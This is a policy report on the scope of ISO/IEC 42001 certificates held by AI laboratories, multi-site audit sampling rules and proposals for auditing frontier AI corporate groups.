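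Before the outside audit, the organisation has to audit its own system and have senior managers review the results. The certification body then conducts its audit in two stages. In Stage 1, the auditors read the documents, review the proposed scope and decide whether the organisation is ready for Stage 2. In Stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to find out whether people follow the system in practice. At Lab, a Stage 1 auditor would read the procedure for approving a new model. A Stage 2 auditor would pick some of Lab's released models and ask who approved each one, when, and on what evidence.

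A failure to meet a requirement is called a nonconformity. Before an organisation can be certified, it must correct every major nonconformity, and the certification body must accept its plan for correcting any minor ones. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to certify the organisation.

The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a renewal audit at the end, according to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*. Surveillance audits are smaller than the original audit. The cloud company AWS gained certification for four named AI services in November 2024 and reported a year later that its first surveillance audit had produced no findings.

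A lot can happen at a frontier developer between annual visits. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), a guide on a personal website, describes special audits after an AI incident or a change of scope, and says that surveillance should pay particular attention to AI systems added since Stage 2. These would be the most valuable visits at a company like Lab, but the guide is weak evidence that certification bodies make them often.

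The boundary can also grow. In 2026 Microsoft added Copilot Studio to the management system for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, extending the certificate to all three, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* (2026).

### Who can object to a narrow boundary

The certification body has the best opportunity to object to the scope, because it reviews the scope before it certifies anything. It could object that the organisation ignored something clause 4.3 requires it to consider, or that the wording would mislead a reader. Suppose Products told customers that it decides which models are safe to sell, but left that decision out of its scope. The certification body could refuse a certificate until Products included the decision or stopped making the claim.

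The certification body couldn't require Lab to seek a certificate as well. It also has a commercial reason to be accommodating, since Products pays its fee and could hire a competitor next time. Schellman, which certified Anthropic, has an independent committee to safeguard its impartiality, and accreditation bodies supervise certification bodies under their own rules.

Directors and internal auditors can ask for a wider boundary for any reason. Outsiders have less power. A customer, a regulator or a member of the public can complain to the certification body, and then to its accreditation body, that a scope statement is inaccurate or that a company is using its certificate misleadingly. Sensiba's *Certificate of Registration* (2026), issued to the software company ShareVault, commits Sensiba to act against misleading use. But outsiders have little to complain about if a company truthfully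 describes a narrow boundary.

A large customer could make a wider boundary a condition of buying. That would probably work better than a complaint, but it requires customers outside the group, and Lab may have none.

### What the laboratories say their certificates cover

The table compares the laboratories' public descriptions of their certified systems. An item marked "not stated" may still be covered, because a certificate's scope statement can contain details that an announcement or web page omits.

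| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Anthropic, PBC | Not stated | Not stated |
| Certification body | Schellman | Not stated | Not stated |
| Products and activities | Designing, developing and deploying AI systems | Consumer and business AI products and models | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace, Gemini app |
| Model training | Suggested by "developed" | Suggested by "models" and "producer" | Not stated |
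| Research | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Internal use | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sites | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic (2025) announced that Schellman, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, had certified "our AI management system". The announcement does not quote a scope statement, but it refers to policies and processes for how Anthropic designs, develops and deploys AI systems, so the certificate probably covers at least some model development. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, names the legal entity in its public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) but also gives no scope.

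In a support article, Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 as a credential for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. The article refers readers elsewhere for consumer products, so it doesn't show whether the certified system covers those too. Anthropic provides the certificate through its Trust Center, and a customer who cares about unreleased models should read the scope statement there instead of relying on the announcement.

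OpenAI describes the broadest scope of the three laboratories. Its *Security & privacy* page states that its AI management system covers "consumer and business AI products and models" and that the company acts as both producer and provider. The same page lists only three named services under OpenAI's information security certificate. The words "models" and "producer" are the best public evidence that any of the three laboratories has included model training in the scope of its AI management system.

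OpenAI claims two of the three roles and leaves out that of user. An auditor might still examine how OpenAI tests a model before release, as part of a producer's work. But a company that uses its own unreleased model to write code or run experiments is also a user of AI, and nothing in OpenAI's wording shows that the certified system governs this use. The omission could matter because the Illinois Act and the federal bill both treat internal use as a source of catastrophic risk.

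OpenAI's security page displays a badge with the words "ISO 42001 Certified", but OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products against three audit programmes, none of which is ISO/IEC 42001, and the main text of its Trust Portal doesn't mention the standard either. The most likely explanation is that different teams update different pages. The security page doesn't identify the certification body or the OpenAI company that holds the certificate. Naming the company matters because the group has a nonprofit parent and a for-profit subsidiary.

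Google defines its coverage by product. It announced certification for the Gemini app on web and mobile in *HIPAA and additional ISO certifications for the Gemini app* (2024), and for Google Cloud later the same month. Google Cloud now describes one certificate that includes Workspace and Gemini. The models behind the app come from Google DeepMind, but Google Cloud mentions neither DeepMind nor training.

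A company's name and certificate number may not show what the certificate covers. For example, EY CertifyPoint (2025) certified Google LLC's quality management system under a different standard, ISO 9001, but only for developing and deploying software and supporting customers, and only where these processes serve "Enterprise Customers". Separate extracts list the products and locations, one for Google Cloud Platform and another for Workspace. EY CertifyPoint (2026) kept the same limits. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may have a different structure and need not name the same company.

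We found no certificate that names Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. A CEPA commentary leaves Meta and xAI out of its list of well-known holders, but the list isn't a register, so either company could hold a certificate. Anyone who needs a firm answer can search IAF CertSearch, an international database of certificates, or ask the companies. Because SpaceX has absorbed xAI, they would also have to ask which legal entity would hold xAI's certificate.

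### One company, five systems

Oracle has taken a different approach from a single system described in a phrase. Oracle America, Inc. holds certification from Schellman for five AI management systems, and Oracle lists the services under each:

- Oracle Cloud Infrastructure's AI services, including Generative AI, Language, Speech and Vision
- Oracle Health
- Oracle Life Sciences, including its clinical trial software
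- the Fusion business applications
- NetSuite.

A hospital that buys Oracle Health can therefore see which system concerns it, and that a good result at NetSuite is not evidence about Oracle Health. The company also states its roles for Oracle Health, which are provider and producer.

All five systems belong to one legal entity, so the name on these certificates would be nearly useless without the list. Oracle's marketing blurs the distinction between them. *Advancing Responsible AI for Enterprise Customers (Oracle ISO/IEC 42001 Certification)* (Menhinick and Faini, 2026) says that certification covers the company's "AI services portfolio". This is a fair summary for marketing, but it could lead a reader to assume there was one system and one audit of everything.

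Other companies have drawn the boundary differently. IBM's certificate covers the management system for one model family, its open-source Granite language models, according to Gauthier and Leist in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. Microsoft has a separate certificate for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot from another certification body, Mastermind.

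Microsoft 365 Copilot is the closest real parallel to Products. Its default model is OpenAI's GPT-5, with Anthropic's Claude models as an option. Microsoft reviews the security and privacy of outside model providers before it integrates their models. An auditor of Copilot's management system can check that Microsoft carried out those reviews, but the training happened at other companies, outside the system's boundary. A customer that wants evidence about the training also has to look at OpenAI's or Anthropic's certificate and check that there is no gap between the two boundaries.

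### What a certificate can prove

ShareVault's certificate includes an unusually explicit disclaimer that it "shall in no way imply that the organization's products, processes or services" are certified, even those within its scope. A certified organization can still have a poor product or process. It is also wrong to call a model certified, or an AI system, which Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* defines as an application that uses models.

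If Lab obtained a certificate that covered training and evaluation, a customer could reasonably conclude that Lab had put named people in charge of AI risk, that it assessed risks by a written method, and that an outside auditor had sampled its records and found no serious departure from the standard. This is useful to know about a company whose work is otherwise hidden.

The customer couldn't conclude that Lab's assessments were right. Lab sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, so a company with a high tolerance for risk could satisfy the auditor if it documented that tolerance and acted consistently with it. The Illinois audit has much the same weakness, since its auditor measures a developer against a framework the developer wrote.

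The customer also couldn't conclude anything about Cloud unless the certificate's scope included it. If a thief copied the weights from Cloud's servers, Lab's certificate might be accurate both before and after the theft. If Products displayed Lab's certificate on its website, the certificate wouldn't cover how Products monitors misuse.

### Is it worth having?

The case for certification is that it regularly brings an outsider into the company and obliges managers to write things down. If Lab must record who can stop a release, it's harder for anyone to claim afterwards that the decision was somebody else's. Those records would also help a statutory auditor or an investigator. Snowflake points out that a developer can offer this evidence without disclosing proprietary details of its models. That makes the evidence easier to obtain than access to the models themselves.

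Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a certified AI video company, told CEPA that standards gave his firm "structure around AI-specific risk management, data security, and privacy". This is modest evidence because he is describing his own company's credential, and Synthesia doesn't train frontier models. CEPA expects small vendors to struggle with the cost of consultants and auditors, so a missing certificate may reflect a small budget rather than careless management.

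Critics can reply that a clean result is close to guaranteed because the company chooses the boundary, the controls, the risk criteria and the auditor. The published results give this argument some support. AWS had no findings, and Microsoft's Copilot audit in 2026 recorded no nonconformities or suggestions for improvement, according to Help Net Security.

But a clean result doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient, because a rich company that prepared for months would probably get one too. The better defence of certification is that it makes the company put its choices on record. A customer who has the scope statement and the statement of applicability can see what the company left out and decide whether it matters. I think this defence is sound for a bank with a procurement department but weak for the public, who usually see only the badge.

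Companies' own publicity can also overstate what a certificate shows. Manfra (2024), in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, told customers that the certificate gives further assurance that Google Cloud's AI services meet "industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations". The standard leaves the choice of controls to the company, so it can't support so broad a claim about the services themselves. Laboratories could easily remove much of the confusion by printing the full scope statement beside the badge, listing the legal entities and sites covered and stating plainly whether the scope includes training, unreleased models and internal use.

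## How do accreditation rules treat a parent with many sites and subsidiaries?

A corporate group can hold one certificate for all its companies if they follow a single management system and someone in the group has the authority to make every site correct its faults. The certification body may then visit only a sample of the sites that do similar work. Frontier training is unlikely to resemble the work at any other site, so under the rules auditors should have to visit the site where it happens, provided that the certificate covers training and the certification body understands what each site does.

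### Who checks the certification body

Some of the rules bind accreditation bodies, and others bind the certification bodies they supervise.

| Document | Who must follow it | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011:2017 | Accreditation bodies | How they assess and accredit certification bodies |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 | Bodies that certify any kind of management system | Competence, impartiality, audits and certificates |
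| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Extra requirements for AI |
| Mandatory documents of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) | Accreditation bodies and certification bodies | How to apply the standards consistently, for example to many sites |

Accreditation bodies in an international recognition arrangement also use peer teams to evaluate one another regularly, so that other countries can accept certificates issued under each member's accreditation.

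ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006 as building on ISO/IEC 17021-1, so a body that certifies AI management systems has to meet both. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 required the audit team to understand the client's "technical area", meaning the field of AI, its application or both (ISO/IEC, 2025). Team members can cover this knowledge between them. The draft's examples of fields are broad, such as computer vision and natural language processing. A team could therefore meet the requirement with expertise in language processing but know little about how a frontier model might help someone build a weapon.

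The draft also prohibits a certification body from carrying out a client's internal audits or advising the client on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. This rule names only the client, so if Lab were the client, the draft wouldn't expressly stop the certification body from advising Cloud, although the general impartiality rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 might. The Illinois audit has a similar gap.

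A certification body must also have insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. Lab's turnover is $10 million a year, and the whole group's is $1.11 billion. According to a note in the draft, the possible damage also depends on the client's AI systems, so a careful certification body wouldn't insure itself as if Lab were a small software firm.

### An accreditation has its own scope

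A certification body's accreditation covers only the kinds of certification for which the accreditation body has assessed it. The recognition arrangement sorts these kinds by activity, such as product certification, and then by standard. A firm accredited to certify quality management systems can't issue an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate until its accreditation body has assessed it for that standard too. It might still sell an unaccredited certificate, which could look much like an accredited one.

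Accreditation for management systems doesn't extend to products either. A body that wanted to issue accredited certificates for AI models would need accreditation under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. It could then use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence, but it would also have to assess the product.

A customer should therefore check that the accreditation covered ISO/IEC 42001 on the day the certificate was issued. For example, no certificate issued before January 2026 could have carried the UK Accreditation Service's accreditation for that standard.

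### The successor to IAF

IAF ceased operations on 1 January 2026. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced IAF and its counterpart for laboratories and inspection bodies, ILAC. Existing accreditations remain recognised during the change, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations*.

Under Global ACI's *Approved Resolutions Second General Assembly* (2025), the IAF mandatory documents also stay in force for peer evaluations until Global ACI adopts equivalents, so accreditation bodies still have a reason to enforce them. The members also listed the IAF documents whose revision Global ACI would continue, including those on audit time and on certification bodies that work in several countries. The list did not include IAF MD 1, the multi-site document, and the resolution gives no date for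 replacing it. A group preparing for an audit should therefore first check whether Global ACI has issued its own version.

A statute that requires certificates recognised by "IAF" would name a body that no longer operates. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) explains to regulators how to refer to the new organisation.

### One system under a central function

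The latest edition of MD 1 that IAF lists is Issue 3, published in October 2023 (IAF, 2023). ISMS-AC's Japanese translation, *ＩＭＳ認証機関認定の実施に係る指針ＭＤ1* (2023), contains the same rules on sampling, failed sites and certificates as the English text.

A multi-site organisation needs a single management system and a central function, the part of the organisation that runs it. The central function must:

- have authority to define, establish and maintain the system
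- include every site in its internal audits
- collect and analyse data from every site
- be able to require corrective action at any site.

It need not be at headquarters or even in one place, but the organisation can't subcontract it to an outsider.

The organisation also doesn't have to be a single legal entity. MD 1 treats the division between companies as "generally irrelevant" to the audit, as long as every site has a legal or contractual link with the central function. Lab, Cloud and Products could therefore all count as sites of one organisation for certification, although Illinois would regulate only Lab.

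If Lab and Products each run their own management system, MD 1 doesn't apply and the certification body must audit each site as a separate organisation. A consultancy or an "artificial organization" also may not gather independent organisations under one system. Otherwise, a consultant could sell shares in a single certificate to dozens of unrelated firms.

The outside contractor that runs evaluations for the group is a borderline case. A contract can provide the necessary link to the group, and IAF gives franchise stores as an example of sites suitable for sampling. But the contractor would have to follow the group's system, accept its internal audits and take corrective action when the group required it. An evaluator that agreed to this might lose some of the independence that made its results useful, so the group would probably do better to treat the contractor as a supplier.

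Counting sites also takes some judgement. European Accreditation's *Question 45.3 IAF MD1:2018* (2023) advises that two factories in one complex can count as a single site even if their addresses differ. An online workplace can also be a site. IAF gives the example of a design and development organisation whose staff all work remotely. Lab's researchers could therefore form one virtual site while the computers they use are in several data centres. Anthropic rents capacity at COLOSSUS II from SpaceX, and whether it should count COLOSSUS II as one of its sites would depend on how much of the work there it controls.

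### How many sites the auditors visit

Auditors may sample only among sites that carry out "very similar" work, such as the branches of a bank. The minimum sample for the first audit is the square root of the number of sites, rounded up. Each yearly surveillance audit requires 0.6 times the square root. The renewal audit requires the full square root, or 0.8 times the square root if the system has worked well. The auditors also visit the central function at the first audit, at renewal and at least once every calendar year.

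With 25 similar sites, auditors visit √25 = 5 at the first audit, 0.6 × 5 = 3 at each surveillance audit, and 5 at renewal, or 4 if the organisation has a good record. European Accreditation (2023) considered the smallest case, an organisation with two sites besides its central function. Because sample sizes are rounded up, auditors must visit both sites at the first audit and again at renewal, so the organisation can't alternate between them.

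Suppose the certification body wrongly treated all 25 of the hypothetical group's sites as similar and picked 5 at random. The chance of missing the training site would be 20/25, or 80%. Two surveillance audits of 3 sites each would follow. Even if these covered only new sites, the auditors would visit only 11 sites in three years and would have a 14/25, or 56%, chance of never visiting the training site.

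MD 1 requires at least a quarter of the sample to be random, which means 2 of the 5 sites after rounding up. The certification body must choose the other 3 to differ as much as possible, taking into account complaints, earlier audit results, the size of sites and the complexity of their work, among other things. Good judgement would put the training site in the sample. But if the auditors chose 3 ordinary offices and then drew 2 of the remaining 22 sites at random, they would miss the training site 91% of the time, which is worse than with a purely random sample.

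The certification body must also take a larger sample when the risk is higher, but this is a poor substitute for choosing the right site. A random sample of 10 of the 25 sites would still miss the training site 60% of the time.

The similarity condition, which allows sampling only among sites that do similar work, is a better safeguard. If sites do significantly different work, the auditors must visit all of them at the first audit and at renewal, and 30% of them, rounded up, in each surveillance year. When a group has both kinds of site, the certification body samples the similar ones and applies the stricter rule to the rest.

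For illustration, suppose that the 25 sites are one training site, eight similar data centres and 16 similar offices.

| How the certification body classifies the sites | First audit | Each surveillance audit | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 similar | 5 | 3 | 5, or 4 after a good record |
| One training site, eight data centres, 16 offices | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 8 |
| All 25 different | 25 | 8 | 25 |

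Each figure excludes the central function, which the auditors also visit. In the middle row, the auditors visit the training site every year, because 30% of one site rounds up to one. This requires only three more visits at the first audit than the wrong classification does. But if the group had three unusual sites, 30% would still round up to one, and the training site could go a year or more without a visit.

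These are the default numbers. More specific rules for a particular kind of certification override MD 1, and the contents list of the ISO/IEC (2025) standard includes a separate clause on multi-site sampling for AI management systems. A certification body has to check its sample against that clause too.

### Recognising the training site

MD 1 doesn't define "very similar", so whether sites can be sampled depends on how closely the certification body examines them. The certification body must find out what happens at each site before it plans the audit, and it must record why it thinks sampling is justified. Much of the information about the sites comes from the client. A group could accurately describe ten of its sites as "AI engineering offices" when one trains frontier models and the other nine write customer software, but it would be wrong to classify all ten as very similar.

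An auditor could test the description by asking where the largest training runs take place, who can start one, and where people can copy the weights. The answers may involve two places, since researchers can start a run in one city on computers in another. The data centre may be the more important site to visit when checking security, while the office where the researchers and their managers work would be more important when checking how they decide whether to continue training after a worrying test result.

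The certification body also has to audit every process in the certificate's scope. If the scope includes model training, an audit programme that omits it breaks this rule, even if the programme samples the correct number of sites. But auditors may work remotely where the process allows it, so this rule alone doesn't guarantee that an auditor visits any site in person.

Neither safeguard helps if the scope leaves training out, because the auditors could then follow MD 1 perfectly without going near the training site.

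Square-root sampling suits a chain of shops, because a fault in one shop suggests what might be wrong in others, and no single shop can do much harm. ANSI, the American standards institute, says MD 1 aims to provide adequate confidence in every site while keeping the audit economically feasible. This approach is reasonable when risk is spread evenly. In a frontier AI group, however, most of the catastrophic risk may be at two or three sites, and 20 clean visits elsewhere would provide little evidence about them.

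### What the certificate must list

A multi-site certificate must give the name and address of every site it covers and, where applicable, the legal entities. If a site performs only some of the certified activities, the certificate must state which ones. It must also mark temporary sites as temporary.

For the hypothetical group, a proper certificate would show that Lab's site trains and evaluates models, that Cloud's data centres store the weights, and that Products' offices sell access. A reader could then see if the training site was missing. But none of the laboratories names its sites in its public descriptions of its certificates. The published ISO/IEC 42006 also has a certificate template, but only in an informative annex, which certification bodies needn't follow.

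Sometimes a company wants a separate document for one site, perhaps to show its customers. That document must state that the certified system belongs to the whole organisation, list the site's covered activities, refer to the main certificate, and say that it is valid only while the main certificate is. It can't be in the name of the site or the subsidiary, suggest that either is certified, or declare that the site's processes conform to the standard.

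If the group held a certificate through Parent, Products could therefore show customers that its sales work is part of a certified system, but it couldn't call itself an ISO/IEC 42001-certified company on that basis. A sister company missing from the list couldn't use the certificate to make either claim.

Enforcement is harder, because these rules bind certification bodies, which control their clients by contract. Suppose Lab alone held a certificate and Cloud put the badge on its website. The certification body could complain to Lab, but Lab has no power over Cloud. If Parent were the client, the certification body could complain to Parent, which could order Cloud to remove the badge. Certifying a group through its parent makes false claims by subsidiaries easier to stop and brings more sites into the audit.

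### When one site fails

A major nonconformity at any site blocks the certificate for the whole organisation until the site has corrected it. If auditors found that Lab had repeatedly started using new models internally without the approval its own procedure required, and judged this a major nonconformity, Products couldn't receive its part of the certificate either. The group would also have to investigate whether other sites had the same fault and, if so, correct it at the central function and at each affected site. The certification body would have to visit more sites, or visit more often, until it was satisfied that the group had regained control.

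The group can't remove a "problematic" site from the scope during the certification process in order to get certified. After certification, if any site stops meeting the conditions for keeping the certificate, the certification body withdraws the whole certificate.

This gives Parent a strong reason to care about a small subsidiary, since a failure at Lab could make Products lose a credential that its customers expect. But an auditor could also be tempted to call a major finding minor because it would otherwise hold up 25 sites, especially if the group is a large client.

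A group can also avoid the risk by leaving a site out of its certification from the start. MD 1 prohibits dropping a site to get around a nonconformity, but it doesn't require the group to include the site in the first place. Separate management systems also limit the effect of a failure. Oracle has five, each with its own certification, so a failure in one need not affect the others. This arrangement is legitimate and may be clearer for customers, but in a frontier group it would allow Products to keep its certificate even if Lab failed its audit or was never audited.

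### Can a parent with no operations hold a certificate?

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would find little to examine at a parent that only owns shares, because the parent doesn't develop, provide or use AI systems itself. A certificate limited to the parent's office might show that the board has an AI policy, but it would provide almost no evidence about the subsidiaries' models.

A certificate for the group as a single organisation, with Parent as its central function, could be more useful than any certificate held by a subsidiary. It would bring the training, the weights and the sales under one audit. Because MD 1 requires the certification body to establish how the sites connect, that audit would also cover the handovers between companies, which separate audits can easily miss.

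MD 1 excludes an "artificial organization", in which one independent organisation has gathered together others. A shell company with subsidiaries may look like one, but the exclusion doesn't seem to cover it, because companies under common control aren't independent of each other in the ordinary sense. The franchise example suggests that separate ownership alone doesn't make sites independent either. The exclusion might still apply to a parent set up merely to hold a certificate if its subsidiaries ignored it.

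Ownership would not be enough to make Parent a central function. Owning Cloud lets Parent replace Cloud's directors, but MD 1 requires the central function to show that it can change how the system operates at every site. Someone has to run the internal audits, analyse the results and follow up corrective actions. Parent could hire a small team for this, or give the work to Lab employees, as long as Cloud and Products had to obey them. It couldn't hand the function to an outside consultancy.

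The OpenAI Foundation's power over the board of OpenAI Group is about as strong a legal link as a parent can have. An auditor would still need evidence that the Foundation, or staff acting on its authority, runs the management system before treating the Foundation as a central function.

The best evidence would be a correction that a subsidiary didn't want to make. An auditor could ask Parent for a case in which its team found a fault at Cloud, ordered a change that cost money or delayed a product, and later checked that Cloud had made it. If the team had found nothing to correct in 25 sites, the auditor would have good reason to ask how thoroughly the team had checked.

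## What should an audit of a frontier AI group examine?

An audit of a frontier AI group should examine each activity that could cause or prevent a catastrophe, and every company that controls such an activity, even if it doesn't train models. Since 2025, researchers have published detailed proposals for auditing frontier developers. They broadly agree that testing models isn't enough, but they write mostly about a single "company" or "developer". To apply their proposals to a group, an auditor must first work out which companies to include.

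### The trouble with auditing one part

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for auditing a whole organisation. Under its proposal, independent auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims, and would judge its systems and practices against outside standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft and sabotage, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

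They worry most about what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part of a company, reaches a correct conclusion about it, and wrongly treats that conclusion as true of the whole. They describe four kinds, each of which could easily happen in the hypothetical group.

| Abstraction error | What goes wrong | How it could happen in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio blindness | The auditor checks the best-known model and misses a riskier one | Products sells a well-tested model while Lab's researchers use a newer one |
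| Configuration drift | Someone changes the system's settings after the audit | Products relaxes a filter that the auditor had tested |
| Unsafe assembly of safe parts | Components that are safe alone become dangerous together | Lab's model refuses harmful requests in a chat, but Products connects it to tools that let it act over many steps |
| Mismatched security boundaries | The public product is secure but the company's secrets aren't | Products has a well-defended service, while too many people at Cloud can copy the weights |

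To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at a developer's governance and computing hardware as well as its models and systems. Hardware matters because a large training run occupies many chips for a long time, so records of chip use can reveal a run that the company never disclosed. If Lab trains on Cloud's computers, Cloud has those records.

An audit should examine governance because an auditor who reads a safety report needs to know who wrote it, what incentives the writer had and who could overrule it. It should also cover internal use, because a model can do harm without being released publicly. In January 2026 outside assessors still concentrated on models, and Brundage and colleagues knew of none who had explicitly assessed a frontier developer's safety and security culture.

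### Model, system and governance

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) group what an audit should examine by the kind of control the auditor checks. Internal auditors report to a company's board on whether its controls work. They may be employees, outside contractors or a mix of both.

At the model level, auditors check whether tests for dangerous capabilities are valid and whether safeguards block harmful requests. At the system level, they check whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in daily use. At the governance level, they check whether the right people make decisions with the right information, and whether those people can halt a release in practice.

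Model-level findings cost the most and go out of date fastest, because attackers keep inventing ways around safeguards. Governance-level findings are cheap and last longer, since companies rarely change who has authority over what. Gomez and colleagues warn against auditing only governance, as a parent company might therefore be tempted to do. Their example is Equifax, a credit agency that had risk registers and incident policies on paper in 2017 but failed to patch known weaknesses, which attackers then exploited. Parent's board could likewise keep excellent minutes while Cloud left the model weights exposed.

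The three levels also need different timetables. Gomez and colleagues consider yearly audits suitable for governance and slow-changing systems. But they report that developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so about three could appear between yearly audits. They suggest checking models and fast-changing systems more often, and doing a quick, limited review within six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. More frequent audits take engineers and safety staff away from their work, so Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the riskiest areas.

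They favour a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. In a group, someone must decide which company employs that executive. A chief audit executive at Lab would have no automatic right to enter Cloud. One at Parent could obtain access to every subsidiary, but might have to criticise the board that approved Lab's budget and release schedule.

### How much can an auditor rule out?

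Two audits of the same company can justify very different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could detect | What could remain hidden | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks. Queries to several versions of a model, plus selected documents and interviews | Obvious dangers and failures in one system | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
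| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some view of the model's internal workings, records of decisions, and interviews across departments | Carelessness, selective reporting of test results, and broken rules in the areas sampled | Problems elsewhere, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
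| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Checks on hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception by a determined and well-funded company | New methods of evasion and compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they judged the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if significant investment began soon. They describe the costs as very uncertain.

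The case for these levels rests on reasoning and on experience in other industries, since few people have yet audited a frontier developer in this way. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports among the first AAL-1 audits. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Gomez and colleagues, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* was written partly by people who work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR, and who therefore have an interest in the demand for them.

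Readers learn little from an assurance level unless they also know which parts of the group the audit covered. A group could truthfully announce an AAL-2 audit of Lab even if nobody had examined Cloud. An AAL-3 audit couldn't leave out Cloud. The auditor would need authority to examine any relevant system and enough records of computer use to rule out large secret training runs, and some of those systems and records belong to Cloud.

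### The standard to measure against

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes reviews in which an outsider checks only whether a developer follows its own safety framework. A separate review would assess whether the framework is adequate. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

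These reviews could vary widely. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm reads organisation charts, board minutes and public statements at a time of the developer's choosing. The developer then announces that a review took place but delays no work, whatever the reviewer found. In the most demanding version, accountants and technical experts work together every year, test a detailed list of controls and publish a summary. The developer delays certain work until it complies in key areas.

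They sort the possible evidence into four types. Suppose Lab's framework promises that a named manager can halt a training run.

- Structural evidence would be a chart that gives the manager this authority.
- Procedural evidence would include the written steps for halting a run, and the messages from an occasion when somebody asked for one.
- Operational evidence would come from interviewing the staff involved or watching them rehearse.
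- Technical evidence would be a system log that shows the run stopping.

An auditor who saw only the chart would know what Lab intended, but little about what would happen. In a group, the evidence may also be split between companies, with Parent holding the chart, Lab the messages and Cloud the log.

Safety frameworks often contain commitments too vague to check. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning each into an objective supported by specific controls. In their example, the objective is to keep a model's safety case accurate after release. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.) The controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls. A group could also record which company operates each control, and the auditor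 could start with any control that has no company listed.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, takes a more selective view of outside scrutiny. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outsiders confirming a developer's tests, testing a model by different methods, or supplying expertise the developer lacks. The most extensive form of confirmation is a "holistic review", in which outsiders trace the developer's reasoning from its test results to its conclusions about safety. In the hypothetical group, that reasoning might begin with an experiment at Lab and end with a decision to let Products start selling.

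The Forum expressly excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance. It presents outside assessment as something developers use at the times and depths they expect to be most informative. There are practical reasons for this, since qualified assessors are few, they have no agreed technical standards to follow, and repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power. But a developer that chooses what outsiders examine can pick its best-behaved model, which leads to portfolio blindness.

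### How the proposals treat corporate groups

Brundage and colleagues use "developer" and "company" interchangeably, and they do not discuss subsidiaries when they explain what an audit should cover. They also exclude companies that deploy someone else's model without significantly extending its capabilities. Read literally, this would exclude Products, even though it sells the model and may be the first to notice misuse. But their reasons for auditing the whole organisation apply equally to a group, because weak storage of the weights can undo every safeguard in the product even if the storage belongs to a sister company.

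Homewood and colleagues likewise describe a review of one company against its framework. They would let reviewers question relevant outside parties, which could include Cloud. But answering an auditor's questions is a much lighter duty than letting the auditor into the server room. They also observe that a review takes longer when several departments hold the relevant information. It would probably take longer still if separate companies held it, each with its own lawyers.

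Gomez and colleagues propose that internal auditors choose their subjects by risk, rather than visiting each business unit in turn. This suits groups well, because auditors would examine a small subsidiary with dangerous models before a large one with ordinary software. But the model, system and governance levels describe types of control and don't identify which company operates each one. The functions that the Frontier Model Forum describes have the same limit, because they are tasks an assessor performs for a developer.

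### A procedure for setting the boundary

The following procedure combines several proposals. Its list of activities and the duty to explain exclusions draw mainly on Brundage and colleagues, and its focus on individual controls draws on Homewood and colleagues. None of the proposals includes the second step, which adapts them to a group.

1. List the activities that could cause or prevent catastrophic harm. The minimum is training, weight storage, evaluation, internal use, release and incident response.
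2. For each activity, find out which company performs it, which company funds it and which companies can stop it.
3. Include every company that holds a needed control, even if it is outside the group.
4. State what the audit leaves out, and why.

In the second step, the auditor should check records as well as ask managers. The auditor can use employment contracts to see who works for Lab and access logs to see who actually works on its models.

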